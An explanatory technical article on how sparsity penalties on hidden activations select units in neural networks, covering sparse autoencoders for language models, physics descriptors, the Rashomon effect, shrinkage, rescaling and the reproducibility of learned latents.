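# Sparsity penalties on hidden activations: recovering real features or choosing one simple solution among many

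## What the penalty is for, and the two ways to read its result

A sparsity penalty is a term in a neural network's training loss that grows as hidden units become more active. It pushes most hidden units to zero and leaves a few to carry the information, and researchers then interpret those few as the variables that matter. Physicists use the method to look for quantities such as magnetization or force, and people who study language models use it to look for the concepts a model works with. Researchers disagree about whether the remaining units really are such variables, mainly because a network can often do a task equally well with quite different units.

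### Activations, bottlenecks and autoencoders

A neural network passes numbers through layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies a simple nonlinear function, often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is the unit's activation, which varies with the network's input even after training has fixed the weights.

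Hidden layers are the layers between a network's input and output, and a bottleneck is a hidden layer that all information used for the output must pass through. The textbook *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* (Dawid, Arnold and colleagues, 2022) recommends looking for an interpretation in the bottleneck. The whole network may have a huge number of parameters, but the bottleneck has only a few units, and one can try to fit a formula to each. A common example is the autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input. Without some limit between input and output, it could just copy the values across. The limit can be a narrow layer or a penalty on activations, which works even when the hidden layer is wider than the input.

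In its usual form, the L1 penalty, it adds up the absolute activations:

total loss = task loss + λ (|a₁| + |a₂| + … + |aₙ|)

The constant λ is the penalty strength. For an autoencoder, the task loss is the reconstruction error, the mismatch between the input and the rebuilt copy.

The same kind of penalty has a different effect when applied to the weights. Zeroing a weight cuts a connection for every input, but a network with few connections may still have most of its units active on any given input. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that language models with mostly zero weights needed circuits roughly 16 times smaller for simple tasks than ordinary models of comparable quality. Sparser weights also made some activations sparser. Having fewer connections makes a computation easier to trace, whereas it is easier to tell what the network detects in a particular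 input when fewer units are active.

### A few descriptors, or thousands of latents

In a scientific model, the bottleneck starts with more units than the researcher expects to need. The penalty switches most of them off for the whole dataset, and the researcher fits a formula to each unit that remains active. If such a unit computes a measurable quantity, that quantity is called a descriptor. For instance, Cybiński, van Zwol and colleagues (2026) used this kind of selection in *TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter* to pick out a few patterns of correlated spins in quantum simulator data.

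Researchers began using sparsity penalties on language models because single neurons in these models tend to be polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied a possible explanation, called superposition. On their account, a network represents a feature of the input as a direction in activation space, and a layer can hold more features than it has units if the directions overlap a little. An n-dimensional space has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n.

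When the directions representing features overlap, a readout of one feature also picks up traces of any others that are active. Rare features are seldom active together, so they interfere little on average. Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

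Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through an even smaller case. Two independent features f₁ and f₂ each equal 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, and a single unit stores their difference, h = f₁ − f₂. A decoder reads f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). When only f₁ is on, h is 1, and when only f₂ is on, h is −1, so the decoder recovers both features exactly in either case. It fails only when both are on, because h is then 0, just as it is when both are off. For p = 0.01 that happens on one input in ten thousand, and the decoder accounts for about 99% of each feature's variance. A linear decoder accounts for at most half of that variance, however rare the features are.

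A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo this packing. It takes the language model's activation vector h as input, computes a large set of hidden units called latents, keeps nearly all of them at zero, and rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of fixed directions:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Here z₁ is the activation of the first latent and d₁ is its direction. The directions are called atoms, and together they form the dictionary. In the two-feature case, a good dictionary would have the atoms +1 and −1. An SAE can still use thousands of latents after training, because sparsity here means that few are active on any one input.

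### Recovery or choice

Elhage and colleagues remark that "cat" and "car" look like features, whereas "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" look like mixtures. The two pairs carry the same information, because each can be computed from the other. But a picture that shows only a cat activates one variable in the first pair and both in the second, so a penalty on activations favours the first pair.

One can read that result as recovery, on the view that there is a fact about which variables are real and that real variables are seldom active together, so the sparse description is the correct one. One can also read it as a choice, in which the data and the task allow several descriptions and the penalty selects the sparsest. Dawid and colleagues describe penalties on weights in much the second way. They note that learning problems often lack a unique solution and that different solutions suggest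 different interpretations, so the penalty removes the remaining freedom and enforces Occam's razor. The researcher supplies that preference for simplicity, and a different penalty might have kept different variables.

The penalty may choose the true variables, but we need an argument to believe that it has. Mathematicians can supply one when the problem is identifiable, meaning that all the best solutions agree apart from harmless changes such as the order of the units. Problems are identifiable only under specific conditions.

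### Many good models, some of them simple

The case for the choice reading goes back to the statistician Leo Breiman (2001), who argued in *Statistical Modeling* that many different models in a class often reach about the same minimum error. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which four witnesses report the same facts but tell very different stories. For example, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five of 30 candidate variables for a regression, and many of them usually come within 1% of the lowest error. Breiman wrote out three such possible equations, and the only variable that appears in more than one of them has a coefficient of −0.6 in the first and −13.2 in the other. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, with new random initial weights each time, and found 32 distinct minima with about equal test error.

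*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) defined the idea formally. For a given dataset, class of models and tolerance θ, the Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose training loss is at most θ above the lowest training loss in the class. The Rashomon ratio is the volume of this set divided by the volume of the whole class.

They then argued that a large Rashomon set tends to contain simple models. Suppose every complicated model has a simple one within a distance δ, as a deep decision tree may have a shallower tree that makes nearly the same predictions. If the Rashomon set contains a ball of radius δ around one of its members, the simple model closest to that member is also in the set and is therefore accurate. If the set contains k such balls that don't overlap, it contains at least k simple models.

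Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, show the effect on credit data with 23 variables. Seven kinds of model, including a random forest and an eight-layer neural network, predicted loan defaults with 70% to 74% accuracy, and a decision tree with only seven leaves reached about 72%. But the models relied on different variables. For example, scrambling a measure of revolving debt raised a logistic regression's loss by 23% but didn't change an additive risk model's loss.

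The geometric argument depends on a large Rashomon set and on simple models that approximate complicated ones, not on the process that produced the data. Both conditions can hold when the true process is complicated, so a simple model's success is weak evidence that it is true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a search would find an accurate sparse model 99% of the time if the true process were sparse, and 90% of the time if it were not. Finding one then multiplies the odds of a sparse truth by only 1.1, so someone who began at 20% should move to about 22%. That update concerns only whether *some* sparse account is true, and the particular one found still has rivals.

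Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, makes this argument for noisy problems, where the same input can have different outcomes. Noise makes overfitting easier, so analysts have to use smaller model classes, in which a larger share of the models look about equally good. Rudin counts vision and language among the problems with little noise, so the effect may be weaker there. If few simple models could succeed on a problem, one that does is better evidence that it has recovered real features.

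Even so, many good models exist in language and vision too. *Revisiting Rashomon* (D'Amour, 2021) describes experiments that D'Amour and 39 colleagues ran on image classifiers, language systems and medical models. They trained copies that usually differed only in their random initial weights and checked that the copies scored nearly alike on ordinary test data. On stress tests, such as pixelated images or changes in pronoun gender, the copies differed far more, sometimes by ten times as much. Rudin's argument still gives less reason to expect simple models among the good ones in language and vision.

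For an SAE, the problem arises at two levels. The language model is itself one of many that training could have produced, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set. That is acceptable if the goal is to understand this particular model. The greater worry is that several dictionaries may reconstruct this one model's activations about equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports the related result that many incompatible explanations of a network's behaviour can meet the same strict causal criteria. It also grants that uniqueness may not matter if the aim is only to predict or control the network.

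### Four claims about a surviving unit

Talk of "meaningful" or "interpretable" units tends to run together four claims:

1. The unit is understandable. A person can say, in words or in a formula, what makes it active.
2. The unit is sufficient, alone or with the other survivors. The network still does its task about as well when it has nothing else to go on.
3. The unit is stable. It comes back when someone repeats the training with another seed, the number that fixes the random choices of a run.
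4. The unit is a true variable. It computes something that generated the data, or something that the model under study uses.

Breiman's five-variable equations are understandable and sufficient, but they may not contain the true variables, since a slight change in the data can replace one equation with another. A true variable also need not be understandable. Elhage and colleagues declined to define features as properties that people can understand, because AlphaFold, a network that predicts protein structures, might rely on a chemical structure that nobody yet understands.

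What counts as a "true" variable also depends on how the method is used. In a scientific model it should belong to the physical system, while in an SAE it should belong to the language model, whether or not it matches a tidy category in the world. Shi and colleagues, who sort claims about features into six levels, also caution that recovering a direction correctly does not establish how the network uses it.

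A unit might be understandable, sufficient and stable and still fail to be a true variable. *Position* (McCormick, 2026) cites the miasma theory, which blamed disease on bad air. Foul smells did predict outbreaks. Suppose a network predicts outbreaks in a thousand districts from two inputs, the smell of the air and a test of the water, through a bottleneck with a single unit under an L1 penalty. Outbreaks occur in exactly the districts where the water carries a certain microbe, and those are also the only districts that smell. The smell readings are perfect, but the water test is wrong in one district out of ten.

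A unit that tracks smell predicts every outbreak, while a unit that tracks the water test makes a hundred mistakes. Training is therefore likely to settle on smell whatever the seed. The resulting unit is easy to understand and sufficient for the task, but it tracks the wrong variable, even though the inputs included a measurement of the right one. Perfuming the air would show this, because the unit would drop to zero while the outbreaks continued. Clearing the sewage would not reveal the error, because it could remove both the smell and the microbe. McCormick notes that sanitation often did improve health, which helped keep the miasma theory plausible.

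## How the penalty switches hidden units off

In the outbreak example, the penalty applied equally to smell and the water test, so the choice between them depended on the task loss. Reducing any single hidden unit's activation lowers the penalty but may raise the task loss.

### One unit under the penalty

Let a be the activation that would minimize the task loss if there were no penalty, and let z be the activation that training arrives at. If the task loss grows with the squared distance between them, the total loss is

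½(z − a)² + λ|z|

For positive z, the slope of this loss is z − a + λ, which is zero at z = a − λ. That value is positive only if a is larger than λ. By the same reasoning, the minimum for a below −λ lies at a + λ. When a lies anywhere between −λ and λ, the loss rises in both directions from zero, so the minimum is zero itself. One formula covers all three cases:

z = sign(a) · max(|a| − λ, 0)

Statisticians call this soft thresholding. With λ = 1, a unit with a = 3 ends at 2, and a unit with a = 0.8 ends at exactly 0. Leaving the weaker unit at 0.8 would add a penalty of 0.8, whereas switching it off adds an error of only ½ × 0.8² = 0.32.

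With a squared penalty, ½λz², the minimum is a/(1 + λ), so the same two units end at 1.5 and 0.4, and neither switches off. The slope of the squared penalty shrinks to zero as z approaches zero, while the slope of the L1 penalty stays at λ. McCulloch, St. Pierre and colleagues (2023) found the same contrast with penalties on weights in *On sparse regression, Lp-regularization and automated model discovery*, which uses networks to search for formulas relating stress and strain in materials. They judged the squared penalty unsuitable for selecting a few terms. The L1 penalty did select them, but it strongly biased the values of those it kept.

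A researcher who wants few active units would ideally penalize L0, the number of non-zero units. But a count jumps from one whole number to the next and gives gradient descent no slope to follow. The L1 penalty is the closest convex substitute, as Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*

### The survival rule

In a real network, a is not known in advance, but the task gradient, which is the rate at which the task loss changes with the unit's activation, takes its place. A unit at zero stays there if its task gradient is smaller than λ, and an active unit settles where the two are equal. Cybiński and colleagues state the rule for an average over a batch of inputs because training adjusts weights that all inputs share and cannot set each activation separately.

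The task gradient on one unit depends on what the other units already contribute. Suppose the next layer adds two activations together, the task requires a total of 3, and the penalty strengths are 1 for the first unit and 1.1 for the second. Training ends with the first unit at 2 and the second at 0. The remaining error of 1 gives both units a task gradient of 1, which equals the first unit's penalty but is smaller than the second's. On its own, the second unit would have reached 1.9 and performed the task almost as well. A unit that is switched off therefore added too little to the units that remained, but it may still carry the relevant information.

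### A floor instead of zero

Soft thresholding gives exact zeros, but training approaches the minimum in steps. The widely used optimizer Adam scales each step by dividing the gradient by the square root of a running average of its recent squares. Once the penalty dominates a unit, the gradient is λ or −λ at every step, so the running average is λ² and dividing gives 1 or −1. The size of the step then equals the learning rate, regardless of λ.

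Suppose the learning rate is 0.01 and the activation has fallen to 0.004. The next step takes it to −0.006, the gradient changes sign, and the following step returns it to 0.004. The activation keeps jittering around zero indefinitely. Cybiński and colleagues derived this floor on the activation's size for TetrisCNN, their network for quantum simulator data. In practice, Adam adjusts the weights that produce the activation, which changes the exact size of the jitter, but its scale still depends on the learning rate.

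A stronger penalty therefore pushes more units down to the floor, but only a smaller learning rate lowers the floor itself. When Cybiński and colleagues held the rate at 0.01 throughout training, the suppressed units' activations stayed around 0.01 and overlapped with those of the weakest active units. When they halved the rate each time validation performance stalled for five passes through the data, the suppressed units' activations fell with it and the two groups separated clearly. Three other schedules for lowering the rate also worked. Cybiński and colleagues count a unit as active if its final activation is well above the floor.

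SAEs with ReLU latents mostly avoid this problem, because a ReLU outputs exactly zero whenever its weighted sum is negative. TetrisCNN's bottleneck units can take either sign, so they have no such range of weighted sums that all give exactly zero.

### The rescaling loophole

Sorting units by the size of their activations makes sense only if size means something, and a plain L1 penalty does not guarantee that. Take a unit with activation z, which the next layer multiplies by a weight w. Now multiply the activation by some c below 1 and the weight by 1/c:

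(w/c)(cz) = wz

A network can multiply a hidden unit's activation z by a factor c between 0 and 1 and divide the unit's outgoing weights by c. The next layer then receives the same input, so the task loss does not change, but the penalty falls from λ|z| to cλ|z|. For a ReLU unit, training can scale down the activation by shrinking the incoming weights and bias. Three units with activations 2, 0.5 and 1.5 have a total penalty of 4 when λ = 1. At c = 0.01 the penalty is 0.04, but all three units are still active. Lu and colleagues point out that every smooth substitute for L0 has this weakness.

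In an SAE, the remedy is to hold each latent's decoder direction, the weights that multiply its activation, at a length of exactly 1. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) follow this common practice in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) describes one procedure. At each training step, the program divides the direction by its length and removes the part of the gradient that points along it, so the direction can turn but not grow. Each activation then equals the length of that latent's contribution to the rebuilt vector, and rescaling can no longer reduce the penalty. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns that without some such convention, an activation of 1 in one dictionary may not have the same effect as an activation of 1 in another.

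A scientific bottleneck usually feeds a network whose weight vectors have no fixed length. TetrisCNN's bottleneck, for example, feeds a network with two hidden layers. Cybiński and colleagues do not work through how rescaling affects the penalty, so the argument in the next three paragraphs is a derivation, not a result they report.

A constraint on weight lengths has to cover every layer after the bottleneck to stop the network from lowering the penalty by shrinking its activations. Fixing only the lengths of the weights that leave the bottleneck would not be enough. Multiplying all the bottleneck activations and the next layer's constants by some c between 0 and 1 also multiplies that layer's ReLU outputs by c, and the layer after it can then compensate with weights 1/c times as large.

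A penalty on the weights can do so, and Lu and colleagues include one in their general SAE loss for this purpose. Suppose it adds μw² for a unit's outgoing weight, and leave aside the incoming weights. After rescaling, the unit costs λc|z| + μw²/c². The cheapest choice of c satisfies c³ = 2μw²/(λ|z|), and the cost there is

(3/2) · (2μ)^(1/3) · (λ|z||w|)^(2/3)

This depends on the activation and the weight only through their product, which rescaling cannot change, so rescaling can no longer be used to avoid the penalty. The combined penalty still favours few units, because one contribution of 2 is penalised less than two contributions of 1. But its strength now depends on μ as well as λ. With λ, z and w all equal to 1 and μ = 0.00001, the penalty on the unit is about 0.04 instead of 1.

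TetrisCNN uses a mild form of this, called weight decay, with a strength of 0.00001. At the initial learning rate, its optimizer directly shrinks each weight by one part in ten million per step, so 100,000 steps would shrink a weight by about 1%. That is too little to prevent rescaling. The limited length of training more likely restricts it, since each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, which keeps falling. The one unit that survives on the Ising data outputs about −4.6 times the magnetization plus a constant, so its scale has not collapsed. However, this unit carries the weakest penalty in the network, so rescaling it would bring the least benefit.

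An experiment in *Sparling* (Gupta, Bastani and Solar-Lezama, 2023) suggests how an L1 penalty can perform when the network after the penalized layer is unconstrained. The model reads three to six digits scattered over an image, through a bottleneck with one unit for every position and digit, about 100,000 in all. With λ = 0.1, the output error was under 1%, but 37% of the units were active. With λ = 1, the error was about 3% and 4.6% of the units were active, which is still several thousand units for at most six digits. With λ = 2, the error rose to 70%. Rescaling would produce accurate output with far too many active units, though Gupta and colleagues suggest only that the L1 penalty may give too weak a training signal. The failure at λ = 2 shows that training did not rescale freely, because a network that could would manage the task at any λ. Gupta and colleagues reduced the active units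 to 0.005%, with an error under 1%, by replacing the penalty with a threshold that lets through only a chosen fraction of activations.

### Shrinkage and the attempts to avoid it

Soft thresholding also reduced the strong unit from 3 to 2, although the penalty was meant only to remove weak ones. This effect, called shrinkage, occurs even when an SAE has found the right latents, because lowering their activations a little reduces the penalty more than it increases the error. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that the penalty also distorts the directions that the SAE learns, so scaling the activations back up afterwards does not fully correct the problem.

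Their gated SAE uses one sum to determine whether each latent is on and another to set the size of its activation, whereas an ordinary encoder uses a single sum for both. The L1 penalty applies only to the on-off part. Since an on-off step has no useful slope, they penalize the positive part of the sum before the step, and they add a loss term that penalizes errors in reconstructing the input from those same values. The two sums share their weights up to a scale factor, which makes the encoder equivalent to one with a JumpReLU, a function that outputs zero below a threshold and leaves larger values unchanged. With a threshold of 1, for example, 0.8 becomes 0 and 3 stays 3. On language models with up to seven billion parameters, gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as ordinary ones for comparable reconstruction. Human ratings did not establish that either kind was easier to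 interpret.

TopK SAEs drop the L1 penalty. They keep the k largest activations for each input and set the rest to zero, so no penalty shrinks the ones they keep. The drawback is that a simple input keeps as many activations as a complicated one. BatchTopK instead keeps the nk largest activations across a batch of n inputs, so the number per input can vary around k.

*Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) reintroduces penalties to TopK SAEs, applying them before the selection. One is an L1 penalty on only the activations that are not selected. The other penalizes the ratio of the activations' sum to the square root of the sum of their squares. This ratio is 1 for the activations (3, 0, 0) and about 1.7 for (1, 1, 1). Multiplying every activation by the same number leaves the ratio unchanged, so the penalty favours concentrating activation in fewer latents without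 shrinking activations overall. Both penalties skip any latent that no input in the batch selects, because it has no reconstruction gradient and a penalty would only kill it.

Jacquier and colleagues tested the penalties on image embeddings from three vision models and measured the similarity among the images that activate each latent. On one of the models, with k = 32, the L1 version raised the average similarity score from 0.35 to 0.47 at equal reconstruction quality. On another, the score rose only from 0.586 to 0.594. They chose λ to give the largest gain on validation data.

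SAEs trained without an L1 penalty can still shrink features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses SAEs trained on reconstruction alone. In one example, three features with values 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 share two dimensions, and the last two point in opposite directions. The stored vector is (0.5, 0.2), from which the SAE recovers 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The strongest feature now appears weaker than the first, and the third is lost. The last two features partly cancelled before the SAE received the vector, so a better threshold cannot recover their original values. Cui and colleagues prove that this problem disappears when features are so sparse that two are almost never active at once.

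### Noise as a penalty

A variational autoencoder (VAE) switches units off by drowning them in noise. For each input, its encoder gives every bottleneck unit a mean m and a spread s, and the activation is a random draw from the normal distribution with those values. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, in this case from a normal distribution with mean 0 and spread 1:

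½(m² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

The penalty is zero when m = 0 and s = 1, so the unit outputs pure noise and carries no information about the input. A unit needs a small spread s to carry a precise value, but a small spread raises the penalty, which is already about 1.8 at m = 0 and s = 0.1.

The noise also fixes the scale, so the rescaling that makes an L1 penalty ineffective does not work here. If training multiplied both m and s by a small c, the logarithm would add −ln c to the penalty, a term that grows without limit as c shrinks. If training shrank only m, the signal would become too small to distinguish from the noise.

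Lu and colleagues explain why VAEs nonetheless make poor dictionaries. The decoder has to block the noise from an unused unit, and training usually does this by setting the decoder's weight on that unit to zero, which switches the unit off for every input. That suits a scientific bottleneck but not an SAE, which needs different units for different inputs. Their hybrid model multiplies each activation by 1 − s, so it can silence a noisy unit on one input and use it on the next.

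Some sparse autoencoders use a different KL penalty, which compares a unit's average activation with a target rate. In the digit task, Gupta and colleagues could not reduce the share of active units below 0.1% with this penalty, even when they gave it a weight of 100,000.

### Charging more for complicated units

All the penalties so far treat the units alike, but a researcher can give each unit its own λ. Each unit in TetrisCNN takes a pattern of one to four neighbouring spins as input, and a unit with a larger pattern can also compute anything that a unit with a smaller pattern inside it can. With equal penalties, several units could supply the same information. Cybiński and colleagues therefore raise λ a hundredfold for each additional spin, from 0.001 for one spin to 1,000 for four.

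Under the survival rule, a four-spin unit needs a task gradient a million times as large as a one-spin unit's to survive. If it survives while the units for smaller patterns vanish, it presumably computes something they cannot. Rescaling weakens this inference but does not necessarily overturn it. Under the weight penalty worked out above, which grows with the two-thirds power of λ, the millionfold difference would shrink to a factor of ten thousand, but the units would stay in the same order by the gradient they need.

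The researcher chooses how the penalty ranks patterns. Cybiński and colleagues suggest that it could instead be larger for patterns that spread over a larger area, or for units that ignore the symmetry of the lattice. Two widely separated spins would get a small penalty if it counted spins but a large one if it measured area. If such a pair and a compact group of three predicted the phase equally well, the choice of ranking would determine which of them appeared in the trained network.

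## Which equivalent solutions the penalty can tell apart

Cybiński and colleagues make the penalty a hundred times larger for each extra spin, which decides in advance which of two interchangeable units should survive. If every unit has the same λ, the decision depends on the sum of the absolute activations. When two solutions do the task equally well and have the same sum, the L1 penalty cannot separate them, and something else, often the random starting weights, determines which one training reaches.

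### Reordering, sign flips and idle units

Swapping two hidden units, along with all the weights attached to them, changes neither the output nor the penalty. Multiplying a linear unit's incoming weights, constant and outgoing weights by −1 also leaves the output unchanged, and the penalty stays the same because |−z| = |z|. So the minus sign has no significance in TetrisCNN's surviving unit, which tracks −4.6 times the magnetization. The sign of a ReLU unit can't be flipped this way, because negating the sum inside it changes which inputs turn it on. Solutions that differ only by these swaps and sign flips have the same interpretation, so the penalty doesn't need to distinguish them.

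*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) catalogues changes that preserve the output of a network with one hidden layer, and proves that they affect the hidden activations in only three ways, by scaling units, duplicating them or adding new ones. Scaling is the loophole described above. An added unit leaves the output unchanged if its outgoing weights are zero or if other added units cancel it. Such idle units can still mislead anyone who studies the hidden layer. With enough of them, two ReLU networks that compute different functions can have almost the same pattern of which inputs produce similar activations. The L1 penalty does favor the network without idle units, because an idle unit increases the penalty without helping with the task.

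### Rotating the hidden space

When the bottleneck units are linear, one can also rotate the whole activation vector and let the next layer's weights rotate it back. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes this equivalence for linear layers.

Suppose the two coordinates of a bottleneck are the true variables, and only one of them is active, with value 1. The activations (1, 0) have a penalty of 1, leaving out the factor λ. A 45° rotation turns them into (0.71, 0.71), which raises the penalty to 1.41. If both variables are active with value 1, however, the same rotation turns (1, 1) into (0, 1.41), which lowers the penalty from 2 to 1.41.

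The penalty is therefore lower for the true variables only if they are not active together too often. Suppose each variable independently equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The average penalty is 2p for the true variables and 1.41 × (2p − p²) after the 45° rotation, so it is lower for the true variables when p is below about 0.59 and lower for the rotated ones when p is above that. Angles in between never give the lowest average penalty.

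For some data the angle makes no difference. If the two coordinates are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, the cloud of data points is round, which is called an isotropic Gaussian. Rotating it produces two coordinates of the same kind, so with a spread of 1 the average penalty is about 1.6 at every angle. In a finite sample one angle will still have a slightly lower penalty than the others, but only by chance, and in a new sample it would probably be a different angle.

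Factor analysis, which explains many measurements by a few hidden factors, has the same problem. *Sparse estimation via nonconcave penalized likelihood in a factor analysis model* (2012) notes that rotating the loadings, the weights that connect factors to measurements, does not change the covariances that the model predicts. The usual remedy is to choose the rotation by a criterion on the loadings, and an L1 criterion tends to pick a rotation that makes them sparse. A penalty on weights can thus distinguish solutions that a penalty on activations cannot, by assuming that each measurement depends on only a few factors.

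### Splitting a quantity between duplicate units

Suppose two bottleneck units compute the same descriptor and the next layer adds them together. If the task requires a total of 2, then activations of 2 and 0, of 1 and 1, and of 0.5 and 1.5 all have a penalty of 2. The penalty is higher only if the activations have opposite signs. For example, 3 and −1 also add up to 2, but their penalty is 4.

The starting activations determine the final split. If gradient descent adjusted the two activations directly, the task and the penalty would together change both by the same amount at every step, so the difference between them would stay constant while both were positive. Units that started at 0.3 and 0.1 would finish at 1.1 and 0.9. With a slightly higher λ on one of them, the difference would grow until that unit reached zero. This is why penalties of 1 and 1.1 left only one unit active in the earlier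 example.

The same tie can occur in the lasso, a linear regression with an L1 penalty on its coefficients. According to *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (Tibshirani, 2012), all lasso solutions for the same data and λ make the same predictions and have the same total penalty, and no two of them give a variable opposite signs. But they may use different variables. In one example with five observations and ten variables, two algorithms found different solutions. The fourth variable had a coefficient of 0.497 in one and exactly 0 in the other, so running only one algorithm would not have shown that this variable was optional.

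Tibshirani also shows that the lasso solution is unique with probability one if the variables come from a continuous distribution. Exact ties arise when some variables are discrete, as spins are, or when someone has processed the measurements first. But if two continuous variables are nearly identical, a tiny difference in noise or scale may determine the unique solution.

A researcher can always remove a tie by adjusting the penalties. *On the Distribution, Model Selection Properties and Uniqueness of the Lasso Estimator* (2017) gives a two-coefficient example where (y − 1, 0) and (0, (y − 1)/2) are equally good solutions for any measured value y above 1. Changing the penalties slightly would leave only one of them, but according to the paper, setting the penalties is itself a choice of which models to consider.

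Adding a squared penalty breaks the tie in favour of sharing the quantity equally, because the squares of 1 and 1 add up to 2, while those of 2 and 0 add up to 4. Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2018), in *Semantically Interpretable and Controllable Filter Sets*, applied both the L1 and squared penalties to the weights of an image autoencoder, because an L1 penalty alone keeps an arbitrary member of any group of highly correlated filters. They could recognise the resulting filters as colours and edges, which they could not do with the L1 penalty alone. Two teams with the same data could therefore report one descriptor or two, depending on which penalty they used.

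Some rules determine the overall structure of the activations but not the individual units. Theiss and colleagues studied the rule that picks the network with the smallest sum of squared weights. In ReLU networks that meet certain conditions, this rule determines which inputs produce similar activations, but their formulas imply that it does not determine the number of units. A unit whose contribution to the output has size 4 adds at least 8 to the sum. Two copies with contributions of 1 and 3 add at least 2 and 6, the same total.

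### One signal through one atom or two

In an SAE, units can stand in for each other without being duplicates. Suppose the input is a signal of size s along a single direction. One atom that points in this direction rebuilds it with an activation of s. Two atoms of length 1, tilted away from the direction by an angle θ on opposite sides, can rebuild it too. Their sideways parts cancel, and each needs an activation of s/(2 cos θ), so the total is

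s / cos θ

At 10° this is 1.5% more than s, and at 60° it is twice s. The L1 penalty is therefore lower for the aligned atom, and the difference grows as the pair tilts further.

The training loss of a TopK SAE does not favor either solution. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) defines this loss as the reconstruction error alone, and both solutions have zero error. Both also stay within the limit on active latents as long as k is at least 2. Using fewer latents than the limit allows does not lower the loss.

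*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) proves that a TopK SAE can rebuild such a signal in infinitely many ways, and that two of these solutions can have almost nothing in common. In three or more dimensions, the pair of atoms can tilt sideways in different directions. The atoms might tilt 60° left and right in one run, and 60° up and down in another. The cosine similarity between atoms from the two runs would then be only 0.25, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones.

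Tilted atoms also appear more important than they are. Switching off only one of the two leaves the other's sideways part with nothing to cancel it. At a tilt of 60°, the squared error is then as large as with both switched off, when the error is the whole signal. At 80°, it is more than eight times that.

### The dominant direction in language models

Real language models can have one large signal along one direction. At a few positions in a text, often including the first, a few dimensions of the activation vector take enormous values. Earlier work linked these massive activations to attention sinks, which are positions that draw much of a model's attention largely regardless of their content. Delisle and Tan examined the middle layers of ten models, including GPT-2 and models from the Pythia, Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and found that a single direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of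 the variance in activations.

They trained TopK SAEs with k = 64 on each model, using several seeds. To rank the latents by importance, they set each one to zero and measured how much worse the language model became at predicting the next token. They counted a latent as returning in another run if that run's dictionary had an atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own atom.

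In five of the models, the most important latents returned less reliably than latents picked at random. An average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 did not return, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random ones. The two Gemma models, in which the dominant direction was weakest, did not show this pattern.

Most of the top latents in the badly affected models had atoms that pointed partly along the dominant direction. Each SAE contained 38 to 106 such atoms, about 1% of those in use, and at most 2.6% of them returned. Their importance also came from cancellation, as in the two-atom case. In four of the models, Delisle and Tan removed only the sideways part of each top latent's contribution, which harmed predictions 88% to 100% as much as removing the whole contribution.

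Adding an L1 term to the TopK loss for GPT-2 increased the share of the top 50 latents that recurred across runs. The share was 6.4% without the term, 14.8% at a strength of 0.03, 52.1% at 0.1 and 94.9% at 0.3. Over the same range, the average number of active latents fell only from 64.0 to 63.5, and the unexplained variance outside the dominant direction went from 13.94% to 13.87%. This variance is a better measure of quality than the overall score, which the dominant direction largely determines. There were therefore many different dictionaries of nearly equal quality, and a term that hardly affected quality was enough to make the runs agree on their top latents.

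The value 0.3 doesn't carry over to every setup. In separate GPT-2 runs, which used clipped gradients and differed in other ways, the same setting switched off almost every latent, and the SAE reconstructed only the dominant direction.

The comparison across SAE types fits the same explanation. For four of the eight models compared, the table shows the percentage of the top 50 latents that reappeared in another run.

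| Model | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6 | 33 | 32 | 47 | 97 |
| GPT-2 | 5.5 | 17.5 | 11.5 | 11 | 100 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 10 | 14 | 12 | 86 | 98.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 80.5 | 72.5 | 76 | 79 | 97 |

TopK, BatchTopK and this version of JumpReLU limit which latents are active but do not penalize the size of an activation. The ReLU SAEs use an L1 penalty, which does penalize size, and they reached at least 95% on all eight models. These SAEs differ from the others in more than the penalty, so the table alone does not prove that penalizing size made the difference.

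The gated SAEs are a better test. Their usual penalty applies to the on-off part and gives no gradient to the parameters that only set the size of an activation. On GPT-2, Delisle and Tan added a size penalty of strength 0.1. When its gradient reached only the size parameters, 89% of the top 50 returned. When it reached only the encoder weights that both parts share, 10% returned, about the same as with no added penalty.

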